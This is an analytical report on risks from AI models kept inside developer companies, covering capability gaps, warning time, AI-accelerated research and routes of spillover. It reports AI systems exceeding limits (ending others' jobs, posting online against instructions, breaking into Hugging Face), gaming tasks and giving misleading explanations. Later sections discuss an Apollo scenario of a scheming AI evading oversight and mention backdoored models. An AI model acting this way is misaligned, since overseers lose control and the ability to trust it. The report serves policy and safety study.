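# Cascading threats to society from AI systems developed in private

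## What does it mean for AI to be developed in private, and why could that endanger society?

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. For weeks or months, and sometimes permanently, hardly anyone but a company's own staff can use its newest model. Outsiders mostly learn what the model can do when the company tells them or when something goes wrong. Some researchers worry that a dangerous ability could emerge during this private period, reach the outside world with little or no notice, and set off harm that spreads from one system or institution to the next.

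*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. External deployment means making the system available to the public, customers or selected partners. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that an internally deployed system is already doing useful work, unlike a system still in development.

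*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which includes any model that a company uses for sensitive work such as AI research or safety testing, even if customers can use it too. This is reasonable, since a model can keep writing the company's code after its public release. The narrower definition, which covers only models that the public can't use, still suits the question of how AI could take society by surprise, because outsiders can try a released model for themselves.

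### One model, from training to limited release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), internal deployment to employees, and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The best detailed record of a model going through such stages is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model.

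During training, Anthropic's staff saved successive copies of the model, known as snapshots. They also had a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Early signs pointed to very strong general capabilities, and for the first time the company withheld a model from most of its employees for 24 hours. With earlier models, staff could start using a snapshot as soon as it passed the tests that run during training.

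In those 24 hours, a small group ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from employees to see how the model would have handled them. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run a copy. The model refused. The group found no evidence of coherent goals at odds with the company's. Research leaders reviewed the findings, and an early version went into general internal use on 24 February 2026.

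Employees then ran into problems that the testers had missed. One researcher asked an early version to end a single evaluation job, and it ended every similar job on the server, including other people's. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents and conceded that it had found the most concerning behaviours only by monitoring internal use. The worst behaviours were rare and tended to appear in long working sessions, which automated tests imitate badly. A year earlier, Stix and colleagues had written that developers may discover what their systems can do by using them.

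Before releasing the model, Anthropic gave it to external testers, including government organisations, who assessed cyberattack skills, weapons-related knowledge, manipulation and the risk of losing control of the system. In the United States, such testing runs largely through a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

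On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic published the system card and opened the model to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Everyone else could read the system card, which is more than 200 pages long, but could not use the model. This unequal access is an example of the private-public gap, which is the difference in capability, or in time, between the best system inside a company and the best one outsiders can use. Such a gap can close within weeks, but as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, a company's exclusive access can also be permanent.

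Outside access has widened since the spring. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who can see training snapshots, source code and monitoring systems as each assessment requires. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that signatories of a voluntary White House accord, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

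### What is different about a system behind closed doors

The model a company uses internally can differ from the public version even when the two share a name. Stix and colleagues describe three ways they can differ: the system's safeguards and permissions, who has access to it, and what they use it for.

Safeguards make a model refuse some legitimate requests and can reduce its abilities, so a company has a reason to loosen them for staff it trusts. Internal systems also tend to get more permissions than the ones customers use. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools with little human direction. A customer's chatbot cannot access the developer's servers, but an internal agent might read the company's private code, write new code and launch experiments on its computers. Stix and colleagues imagine systems with even broader permissions, which could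 alter their own weights, their successors' training or the tools that monitor them.

A company could give access to its whole staff, to chosen teams or to a few executives. Wide access lets many people with uneven expertise use a powerful system, while narrow access leaves fewer colleagues able to notice abuse. Some employees may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request, and could tell the system to favour their own interests. The user can also be another AI system.

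Companies use AI systems internally for tasks ranging from everyday questions to work that would otherwise occupy a whole team. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about automated AI research, in which companies use AI systems to design, train or improve other AI systems. A flaw in a system that helps to build the next model could have wider effects than a flaw in a customer's chatbot, because it could carry over into all later models.

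Much of this was conjecture in April 2025, as the Apollo team acknowledged, but later evidence supports a good deal of it. Helpful-only versions exist, and Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview wider permissions and less frequent supervision than earlier models because it was more reliable. By June 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The evidence that private systems have weaker safeguards is more mixed. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, a practice it tightened after its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. A private system may therefore be well guarded, but outsiders can seldom check.

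### How the argument developed

In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which criticized the common AI safety practice of testing a model shortly before release and treating it as harmless until then. This practice makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful model can endanger people who have never used it, and can do so before a pre-release test takes place: thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it in secret, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training.

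METR also observed that training is harder to undo than deployment. A company can end misuse of a public service by shutting it down, but the model's weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. METR called testing before release necessary but insufficient, and wanted companies to also test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. Companies have made some progress towards this. Anthropic's 24-hour review is one example, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

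The Apollo report followed in April 2025 and paid more attention to the risks to society. It warned that if AI sped up AI research inside a company, the public might have "very little calendar time to notice and react". It examined two scenarios, loss of control over an AI system and a hidden build-up of power by a few people, and proposed internal controls and disclosures in response.

### Four claims to test

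Put together, these concerns form a chain:

1. A dangerous capability appears inside a company before outsiders have anything comparable.
2. The people who would have to prepare for it do not learn of it in time.
3. The capability, or its effects, reaches society.
4. The harm spreads well beyond the first people or systems it touches.

The danger depends on all four claims. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is only about 41% (0.8⁴). But every new frontier model creates another opportunity for all four to hold.

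AI systems can develop dangerous capabilities inside a company before the public has access to them. Anthropic found before release that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. These are flaws that the software's developers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while only 20% expected public deployment.

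When AI is developed in private, some outsiders may learn about a capability too late. A government tester may know about it while the firm that writes a hospital's software knows nothing. Kwon and Casper note that a released product attracts user reports, independent research and press coverage, while internal use produces none of these unless the company chooses to speak. California requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of internal use, but they file those reports privately with a state office. Transformer found that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to tell the public about an incident in which an unreleased model reached the internet and posted its benchmark results there against instructions.

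A spillover is an effect that an AI system developed or used inside a company has on people or systems outside it. In Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers. Most spillovers would presumably stay small, but one could start a cascade, in which one failure causes others and the total harm far exceeds that of the first. A related danger is common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they depend on the same component or share the same flaw.

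### Warning time and response time

Much of the question comes down to a comparison of two lengths of time. Warning time runs from the moment those who must respond learn of a capability to the moment it can do large-scale harm. Response time is how long those people need to put an effective defence in place. Defence comes too late when response time exceeds warning time:

response time > warning time

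The difference between the two is the period of exposure.

In a hypothetical case, a company's private model finds a flaw in a program that hundreds of water utilities use to run their pumps. The company tells the program's maker on 1 March. On 31 March, attackers get a model that can find and exploit the same flaw, so the warning time is 30 days. The response time is 90 days, because the maker has to write a fix, test it and help every utility install it. The utilities are therefore exposed for 60 days, from 31 March to 30 May. If attackers strike in April, many pumps could stop at once (a common-mode failure), and hospitals that run out of water might have to turn patients away (a cascade).

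Real cases will be messier. Some utilities would install the fix in the first week and others never would, so exposure would shrink gradually. Warning time can also be zero, if the first news of a capability is the attack itself. But the example shows how late disclosure reduces warning time. If the model had found the flaw on 1 December and the company had said so that day, the maker would have had 120 days of warning and finished the fix on 1 March, a month before the attackers were ready. The company could have given this earlier warning while keeping the model just as private.

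Companies also have good reasons to develop AI in private. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025), who are among the critics of secrecy in this area, approve of the months that companies spend testing and refining a model before release. They also see the private period as a possible "adaptation buffer", in which defenders use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic gave this reason for restricting Mythos Preview, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Companies have commercial motives as well, since a model that speeds up research is worth more to a firm whose rivals lack it, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive led a company to keep a model private.

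Telling everyone at once would not always help either. METR grants that keeping a capability secret gives some protection, and compares the problem to handling zero-day vulnerabilities, where responsible disclosure does not mean announcing a flaw as soon as it is found. In the invented case, a public announcement on 1 December would have given the utilities their 120 days only if it did not also show attackers where to look.

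## How far ahead of public AI are the systems inside companies, and could the gap grow unnoticed?

Companies have kept finished models to themselves for a few weeks to more than a year. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. Stix and colleagues, who gathered what evidence they could find in early 2025, also cite Voice Engine, a speech generator that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and opened to outsiders only in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

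Most of this became public long afterwards, because companies seldom announce when they finish a model. The evidence for 2026 is better but still patchy.

### What companies were holding in 2026

The firmest dates come from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic does its research and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR identified three recent unreleased models. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. When METR published, Anthropic had held Model 2 for more than three months and had built two successors. Because METR gave only these codenames, outsiders can't tell whether any of the three has since gone on sale.

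Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave a rougher figure in October, in a recorded discussion of Gemini 4 Argon, which Google was then releasing to the public. He said the company would be a couple of models ahead by the time the video appeared, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). In November, OpenAI gave some indication of its own lead when it published a chart of how well its models predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi noted a large improvement up to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

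Axios gave the broadest account on 24 November, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources. It reported that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal and whether to train new ones at all, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some of the internal models reportedly gave misleading explanations of their reasoning. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

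Neither reply denied that a gap exists. Employees who use the private models every day are also well placed to compare them with the public ones. But "far more capable" is not a measurement, and employees worried enough to speak to a journalist may not be typical of their colleagues.

Mathematics provides evidence that outsiders can check. Axios reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

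A proof shows that a private system can do something remarkable, but it is a poor guide to the size of the gap because outsiders cannot tell how much of the achievement came from a better model and how much from spending more on computing. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guessed that companies run their AI with something like 10,000 times more computing power than members of the public do. If he is right, a company could be well ahead even if everyone had the same model.

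### Reasons to withhold and reasons to release

Stix and colleagues expected companies to withhold more as their models improved. A model that can do AI research replaces the scarcest and most expensive labour a company has, and selling it would give rivals the same help. If the first company to build a much more capable system takes most of the market, each company has a reason to keep its progress secret until it has built one. Safe Superintelligence was founded to build a single product and intends to release nothing until that product is built.

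OpenAI has since measured how much its researchers value these tools. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that in October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top 10% of users each used at least $23,000. The company also asked staff how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of computing power and 40% of headcount. When chips are short, these agents also take up capacity that could have served paying customers.

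The main pressure to release is commercial. Training is expensive, a model that no customer can use brings in no sales, and a company that waits may lose customers to a rival. Anthropic now also has stock-market investors to satisfy. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* noted that the company's shares fell below their flotation price for the first time on the morning of the Axios story, but it didn't link the two. The employees who spoke to Axios feared that executives would put profit before safety. In practice, that would mean releasing models too early, which would shorten the gap.

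Business Today describes a middle course in which a company could offer its best models only through particular business, scientific or mathematical applications. The company could then truthfully say it had released the model, even though most people would still be using less capable AI.

So far, the pressure to release models seems to have offset the incentives to keep them private. None of the three Anthropic models in METR's report had gone unreleased for as long as GPT-4 did. There is little sign that the delay before release has grown since 2022, but the capability gap between internal and public models may have grown a good deal because progress is faster now.

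### How a delay becomes a gap in capability

Suppose that capability doubles every D months and that a company holds each new model for H months before releasing it. On any given day the public has what the company had H months earlier. In the meantime the company has gone through H/D further doublings, so its best system is ahead by a factor of

gap = 2^(H/D)

This formula requires a measure of capability that doubles at a fairly steady rate. The usual choice is METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months. After a 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons* gives a growth rate of about tenfold a year, which means a doubling every 3.6 months (12 ÷ log₂10).

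| Delay before release | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (Claude Mythos Preview, to its first partners) | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| 6 months (GPT-4) | 1.8× | 3.2× | 10× |
| 12 months | 3.3× | 10× | 102× |

The right-hand column shows what would happen if progress inside the company ran at twice the current pace. Doubling the pace squares the gap, so a company's lead over the public could grow from threefold to tenfold while it kept to the same six-month release schedule. People who tracked only the number of months would not notice the change.

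These figures need some caution because time horizons come from benchmark tasks, which are tidier than real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from them badly overstate what AI can do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts Mythos Preview's benchmark scores into a horizon of 87 hours. By contrast, among the real tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave their agents in October, the agents completed only 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours.

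If benchmarks overstate the abilities of private and public models by the same proportion, the ratio between them is still accurate. Naam's more damaging claim is that capability on real work is also growing much more slowly than on benchmarks, at least at 80% reliability. OpenAI's numbers show faster growth at lower reliability. In March its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. So the length of task they could finish about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had become better at choosing what to delegate. That is consistent with a doubling time below seven months, but doesn't establish one of 3.6 months.

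Some abilities also appear rather suddenly, so a threefold lead in time horizon doesn't mean that a system is three times as dangerous. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI reached about 0.76, its model began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. If that is right, a private model with a slightly lower score than a public one could do things the public one can't.

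### What happens if AI speeds up AI research

Stix and colleagues used a simple calculation to show how automated AI research might widen the gap. They measured algorithmic efficiency: if it triples, a company can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. They wrote it as

E(t) = E₀ × kᵗ

where E₀ is the efficiency at the start, t is the time in years and k is the factor by which efficiency grows in one year. Without automation they took k to be 3. They then supposed that an AI system "triples" the rate of progress, which raised k from 3 to 9. To find how long the company now needs for what used to be a year's progress, one solves 9ᵗ = 3. The answer is t = 0.5, or six months.

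The arithmetic is right, but the label is wrong. Raising k from 3 to 9 doubles the exponential rate, because 9 is 3², so a year's progress takes half a year. Tripling the rate would require k = 3³ = 27, and a year's progress would then take four months. In general, if research runs s times as fast, k becomes 3ˢ and a year's progress at the old rate takes 12/s months.

Even the milder version would shorten warning time. If AI research ran at double speed, water utilities that need 90 days to install a fix would still need that long, but private systems would improve in those 90 days as much as they previously did in 180.

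The calculation also keeps k fixed once it has risen, whereas people worry most that it would keep rising. A better model speeds up research, which produces an even better model sooner, which speeds up research again. Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months and each generation doubles the speed of research. The next takes 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and the total never reaches 24 months, however many generations follow. Researchers call the extreme form of this a software-only singularity, since it would need no new chips. The wider term for AI that helps to build its successors is recursive self-improvement. According to iXBT, the research firm Gladstone AI published the views of specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in October, and they expected recursive self-improvement to begin in earnest within 3 to 12 months.

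The example depends on each generation doubling the speed of research, which may well not happen, because the easy improvements get used up. If the next improvement is twice as hard to find, a model that searches twice as fast only keeps progress at the same pace.

AI agents also don't speed up every part of research equally. Suppose they make half the work in a project ten times faster and leave the other half unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 55, a speed-up of about 1.8. If the agents did their half instantly, it would still take 50. OpenAI wrote in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* and published in September 2026, that the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Computing power is another limit, because an idea for training a model usually has to be tested on many chips, and writing the code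 faster doesn't shorten those tests.

Pachocki thinks research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, could partly escape these limits. It relies on experiments more than mathematics does, but researchers have also missed simple ideas for years at a time. An AI that found such ideas in quick succession could bring a sudden jump, conceivably as early as 2027. So the disagreement is partly about what holds AI research back. More capable models could speed it up enormously if the main shortage is of good ideas, but not if it is of experiments.

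### What the companies' own figures show

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. With access to internal data, including results for unreleased models, and about 15 staff interviews, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By the formula above, a year's progress at the old pace would now take a little over six months. That is close to what Stix and colleagues had imagined, although they were writing about efficiency rather than benchmark scores.

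METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, which counts against the objection from experiments. But METR was not sure of this, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

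Other figures from Anthropic are much higher, and they show how individual productivity gains shrink by the time they reach the company's results. In informal polls in October, staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already cast doubt on a lower figure in April. It argued that a true fourfold gain would be worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI, including meetings and thinking.

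By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging 8 times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers were getting more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Even if each researcher produces twice as much, a company may progress less than twice as fast because its researchers share the same chips.

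OpenAI's figures fit the bottleneck argument better. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. But the rate varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

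At OpenAI, the work done by AI agents grew far more than the results did. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents' daily output per researcher rose from half a working day's worth of work to 5.7 days' worth. On OpenAI's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, its models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates for the trend since late 2024, although the two periods overlap and the comparison is loose. Most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came from people, but some pretraining researchers developed ideas together with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with important suggestions.

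Pachocki's chart shows a steeper acceleration in 2026 than the benchmark index does, but Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to automation. The chart is also limited because it covers only pretraining. It shows little progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models plainly improved in other ways during that time.

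Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. AI was writing more than 75% of its production code, but humans still had to correct or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The share of changes left entirely to agents had grown only from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The lab's index of model performance on 92 benchmarks had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 points a month before then.

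That is 30% faster, but the difference is not statistically significant. A few months of data may be too little to detect a real speed-up of that size, so the finding is better evidence against a doubling than against a modest gain. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra investment and computing power.

Google's leaders have sounded less cautious. Brin said in the same week that Gemini models were already helping to create their next version. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement and AI for science, wrote on X that Argon now contributes to its own development, iXBT reported. Jain thinks the process speeds up once the team refining a model asks for a share of Argon's time instead of raw chips. The difference in caution may arise because the lab was applying a strict test in a safety document, while its leaders were promoting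 a product. The leaders gave no measurements, so their remarks are weaker evidence than the index.

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR also thought that other causes had played a large part in the acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025.

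Together, the figures suggest that a real speed-up is likely at Anthropic, mainly because of AI, and that a smaller one is plausible at the other two companies. None of the figures yet shows a runaway loop in which each generation of AI arrives much sooner than the last. AI has started to speed up its own development, but people and computing power still limit the effect.

### Which signs would reach outsiders

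Chips and electricity are the easiest things to watch. A company that speeds up by training on far more hardware has to order the chips, build or rent data centres, and find the power. Suppliers, neighbours and investors will notice. According to Google, Argon's extra progress came from training on far more hardware.

A speed-up that comes from better software leaves few such traces. Stix and colleagues warned that it could go undetected until the systems were very advanced. The Anthropic findings partly support this, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The agents use a lot of computing power, but they can run in the same data centres that serve customers, and someone measuring a building's electricity use can't tell whether the chips are running the agents or serving customers.

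Hiring is an ambiguous sign of automation, because a company that automates research might take on fewer researchers or might hire more people to direct and check the agents. At OpenAI, the effort devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly through new hires. Only employees could see the clearest signs of automation there. Researchers asked for less technical help in an internal channel, and one team stopped holding its office hours.

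The models that companies release are a better guide, but a late one. If a company holds every model for six months, outsiders will see a speed-up six months after it began, by which time the private systems will have improved further. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could still have argued that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise did not change pace. Even close observers underestimated the speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

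Ordinary releases would therefore eventually expose a growing gap, as long as companies keep making them. If a company never released its best models, outsiders would depend on published results such as the mathematical proofs, on leaks and on whatever the company chose to disclose. OpenAI has published its log-perplexity figures even though they help competitors see where it stands, and Microsoft followed with a score for its own MAI-2 model. Anthropic has been more guarded. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts to METR's report make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

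## By what routes could a private capability reach society?

A company that keeps a model private decides when to sell it and whether to publish what it discovers. The company has less control over thieves, its own employees and the model's behaviour, and none over rivals building something similar. For each of six routes, the table gives a rough judgement of who would notice first and how much warning defenders outside the company would get.

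| Route | Who would probably notice first | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a system whose abilities nobody fully knows | Users and outside researchers | None to two weeks |
| Publication or use of a discovery | The company | Months if it tells defenders privately first, otherwise days or none |
| Theft or unauthorised access | The company's security staff, if anyone | Usually none |
| An AI system acting outside its limits | The company's monitoring staff, or the victim | None to a few days |
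| Deliberate use by insiders | Colleagues | None, or months if a colleague speaks up early |
| Rivals reaching the same ability | Outside testers | Weeks for other leading companies, months for open-weight developers |

### Releasing a system before anyone knows what it can do

Testers mostly find the abilities they look for, so a company can miss others before it releases a model. Once the model is on sale, far more people try far more things with it, and a user or an outside researcher would probably be the first to find an ability the company missed. If a criminal finds it first, nobody else gets any warning.

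How the company releases the model determines how much control it keeps. If customers reach the model through the company's own servers, the company can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that the developer of such a model permanently loses these options. Users can often remove the model's trained refusals too.

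Even when evaluators are looking for dangerous capabilities, society may get only a few days' notice before a model's weights are published. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result is stronger evidence of the risk to small, poorly protected businesses than to banks.

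In August another Chinese developer, Z.ai, judged its GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while giving selected security partners controlled access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is useful to a security firm, but the water utilities in the earlier example needed 90 days to install a fix.

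### Publishing or using what the system finds

A model's discoveries can reach society even if the company never releases the model. Software flaws are the clearest case, because even responsible disclosure reveals information that attackers can use. When a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can compare the new version with the old one and work out which flaw it repairs. This used to take scarce expertise, so users usually had some time to install the update before anyone attacked.

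Anthropic tested how much of that time remains. Given 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of them without human help. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it produced 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits once the company switched off their safeguards. If a company uses a private model to find and report thousands of flaws, attackers may therefore race to build exploits from the fixes before people install them.

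Scientific results are even harder to contain, because a reader who understands a published method doesn't need the model that found it. But the company chooses when to publish and can tell defenders first. For instance, when private models found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, the companies informed the US government before telling the public. This route could give months of warning, provided the company recognises what it has found.

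A company could also use a discovery and never publish it. If its model found a reliable pattern in a financial market, the company could trade on it for months, and other traders would see their losses but not the cause.

### Theft and unauthorised access

Someone who steals a released model is still behind the company that made it. Delaney and Acharya argue that a state that wanted to catch up would have to steal an internal model soon after training. A model that can do AI research is a more tempting target, because it can also help the thief build the next one.

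In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed a scale of five security levels. Level 1 keeps out hobbyists, while level 5 is meant to withstand the world's best attackers, with precautions like those around nuclear weapons. In 2025 Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level 2. Delaney and Acharya think level 5 would cost more than any single company could afford and would slow the company's research.

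Known incidents have mostly involved access to models or information about them. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, and in 2026 unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview. A company cannot recall a copy of a model's weights the way it can cancel a leaked password. Running a stolen frontier model takes a lot of expensive hardware, which would stop most petty criminals but not a state.

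A competent thief would also keep quiet, so people outside the company might not learn of the theft until the model was used in an attack. Even if the company's security staff noticed the theft at once, they might not know who had the model or what the thief planned to do with it.

Intruders could also sabotage a model instead of copying it. Delaney and Acharya cite research from 2024 in which models passed every safety test and then misbehaved when given a particular trigger. In an earlier experiment, 100 corrupted training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. If the company used the sabotaged model to help train later ones, it could end up releasing the fault to the public.

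### An AI system acting outside its limits

The Apollo report's first main scenario is loss of control. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers trust it with harder projects and more computing power. It then meets obstacles, such as slow ethics reviews and staff who want to change its instructions. When it quietly works around a rule and gets a good result, training rewards the workaround. After many rounds, the system may habitually seek resources and avoid oversight.

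At that point the scenario depends on the system scheming, which the Apollo team defines as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming system would behave well under observation, but when unobserved it could hide copies of itself, sabotage safety research or alter the tools that monitor it. By the time anyone found out, it might have enough control over the company's data centres to carry out large cyberattacks, and its developers might be unable to stop it.

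Several premises of this argument are in dispute. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any ambitious goal will tend to seek power, because resources help with most goals and a system that is switched off can't achieve any. This is plausible for a system with a single overriding aim, but it is much less clear that training produces such systems. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, for example, found no evidence of coherent goals that conflicted with the company's.

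Another premise is that training reinforces hidden misconduct. This has some support. Delaney and Acharya note that OpenAI's o1 exploited bugs its creators had not foreseen, and that Claude sometimes followed a task's literal instructions while defeating its purpose. But cheating on a test is very different from having a lasting drive to gain power, and better grading might stop the cheating.

People also disagree about how long a system could hide such behaviour. At the time of the Apollo paper, researchers had seen only clumsy scheming, and only in controlled experiments. A company that watches its systems closely has many chances to catch one making a mistake. But a very capable schemer would leave little evidence, so a clean record is less reassuring for stronger systems.

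Finally, the company has to give the system broad permissions and leave them in place. It would be natural to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and many dangerous systems would fail at that stage. The system in the Apollo scenario would pass, because it earns trust by doing excellent work.

An AI system can do harm outside the company without seeking power. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the company's monitoring works, its staff are the first to notice such an attack; otherwise the victim is. Either way, the attack has already begun, so there is little or no warning.

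### Insiders who use a private system to gain power

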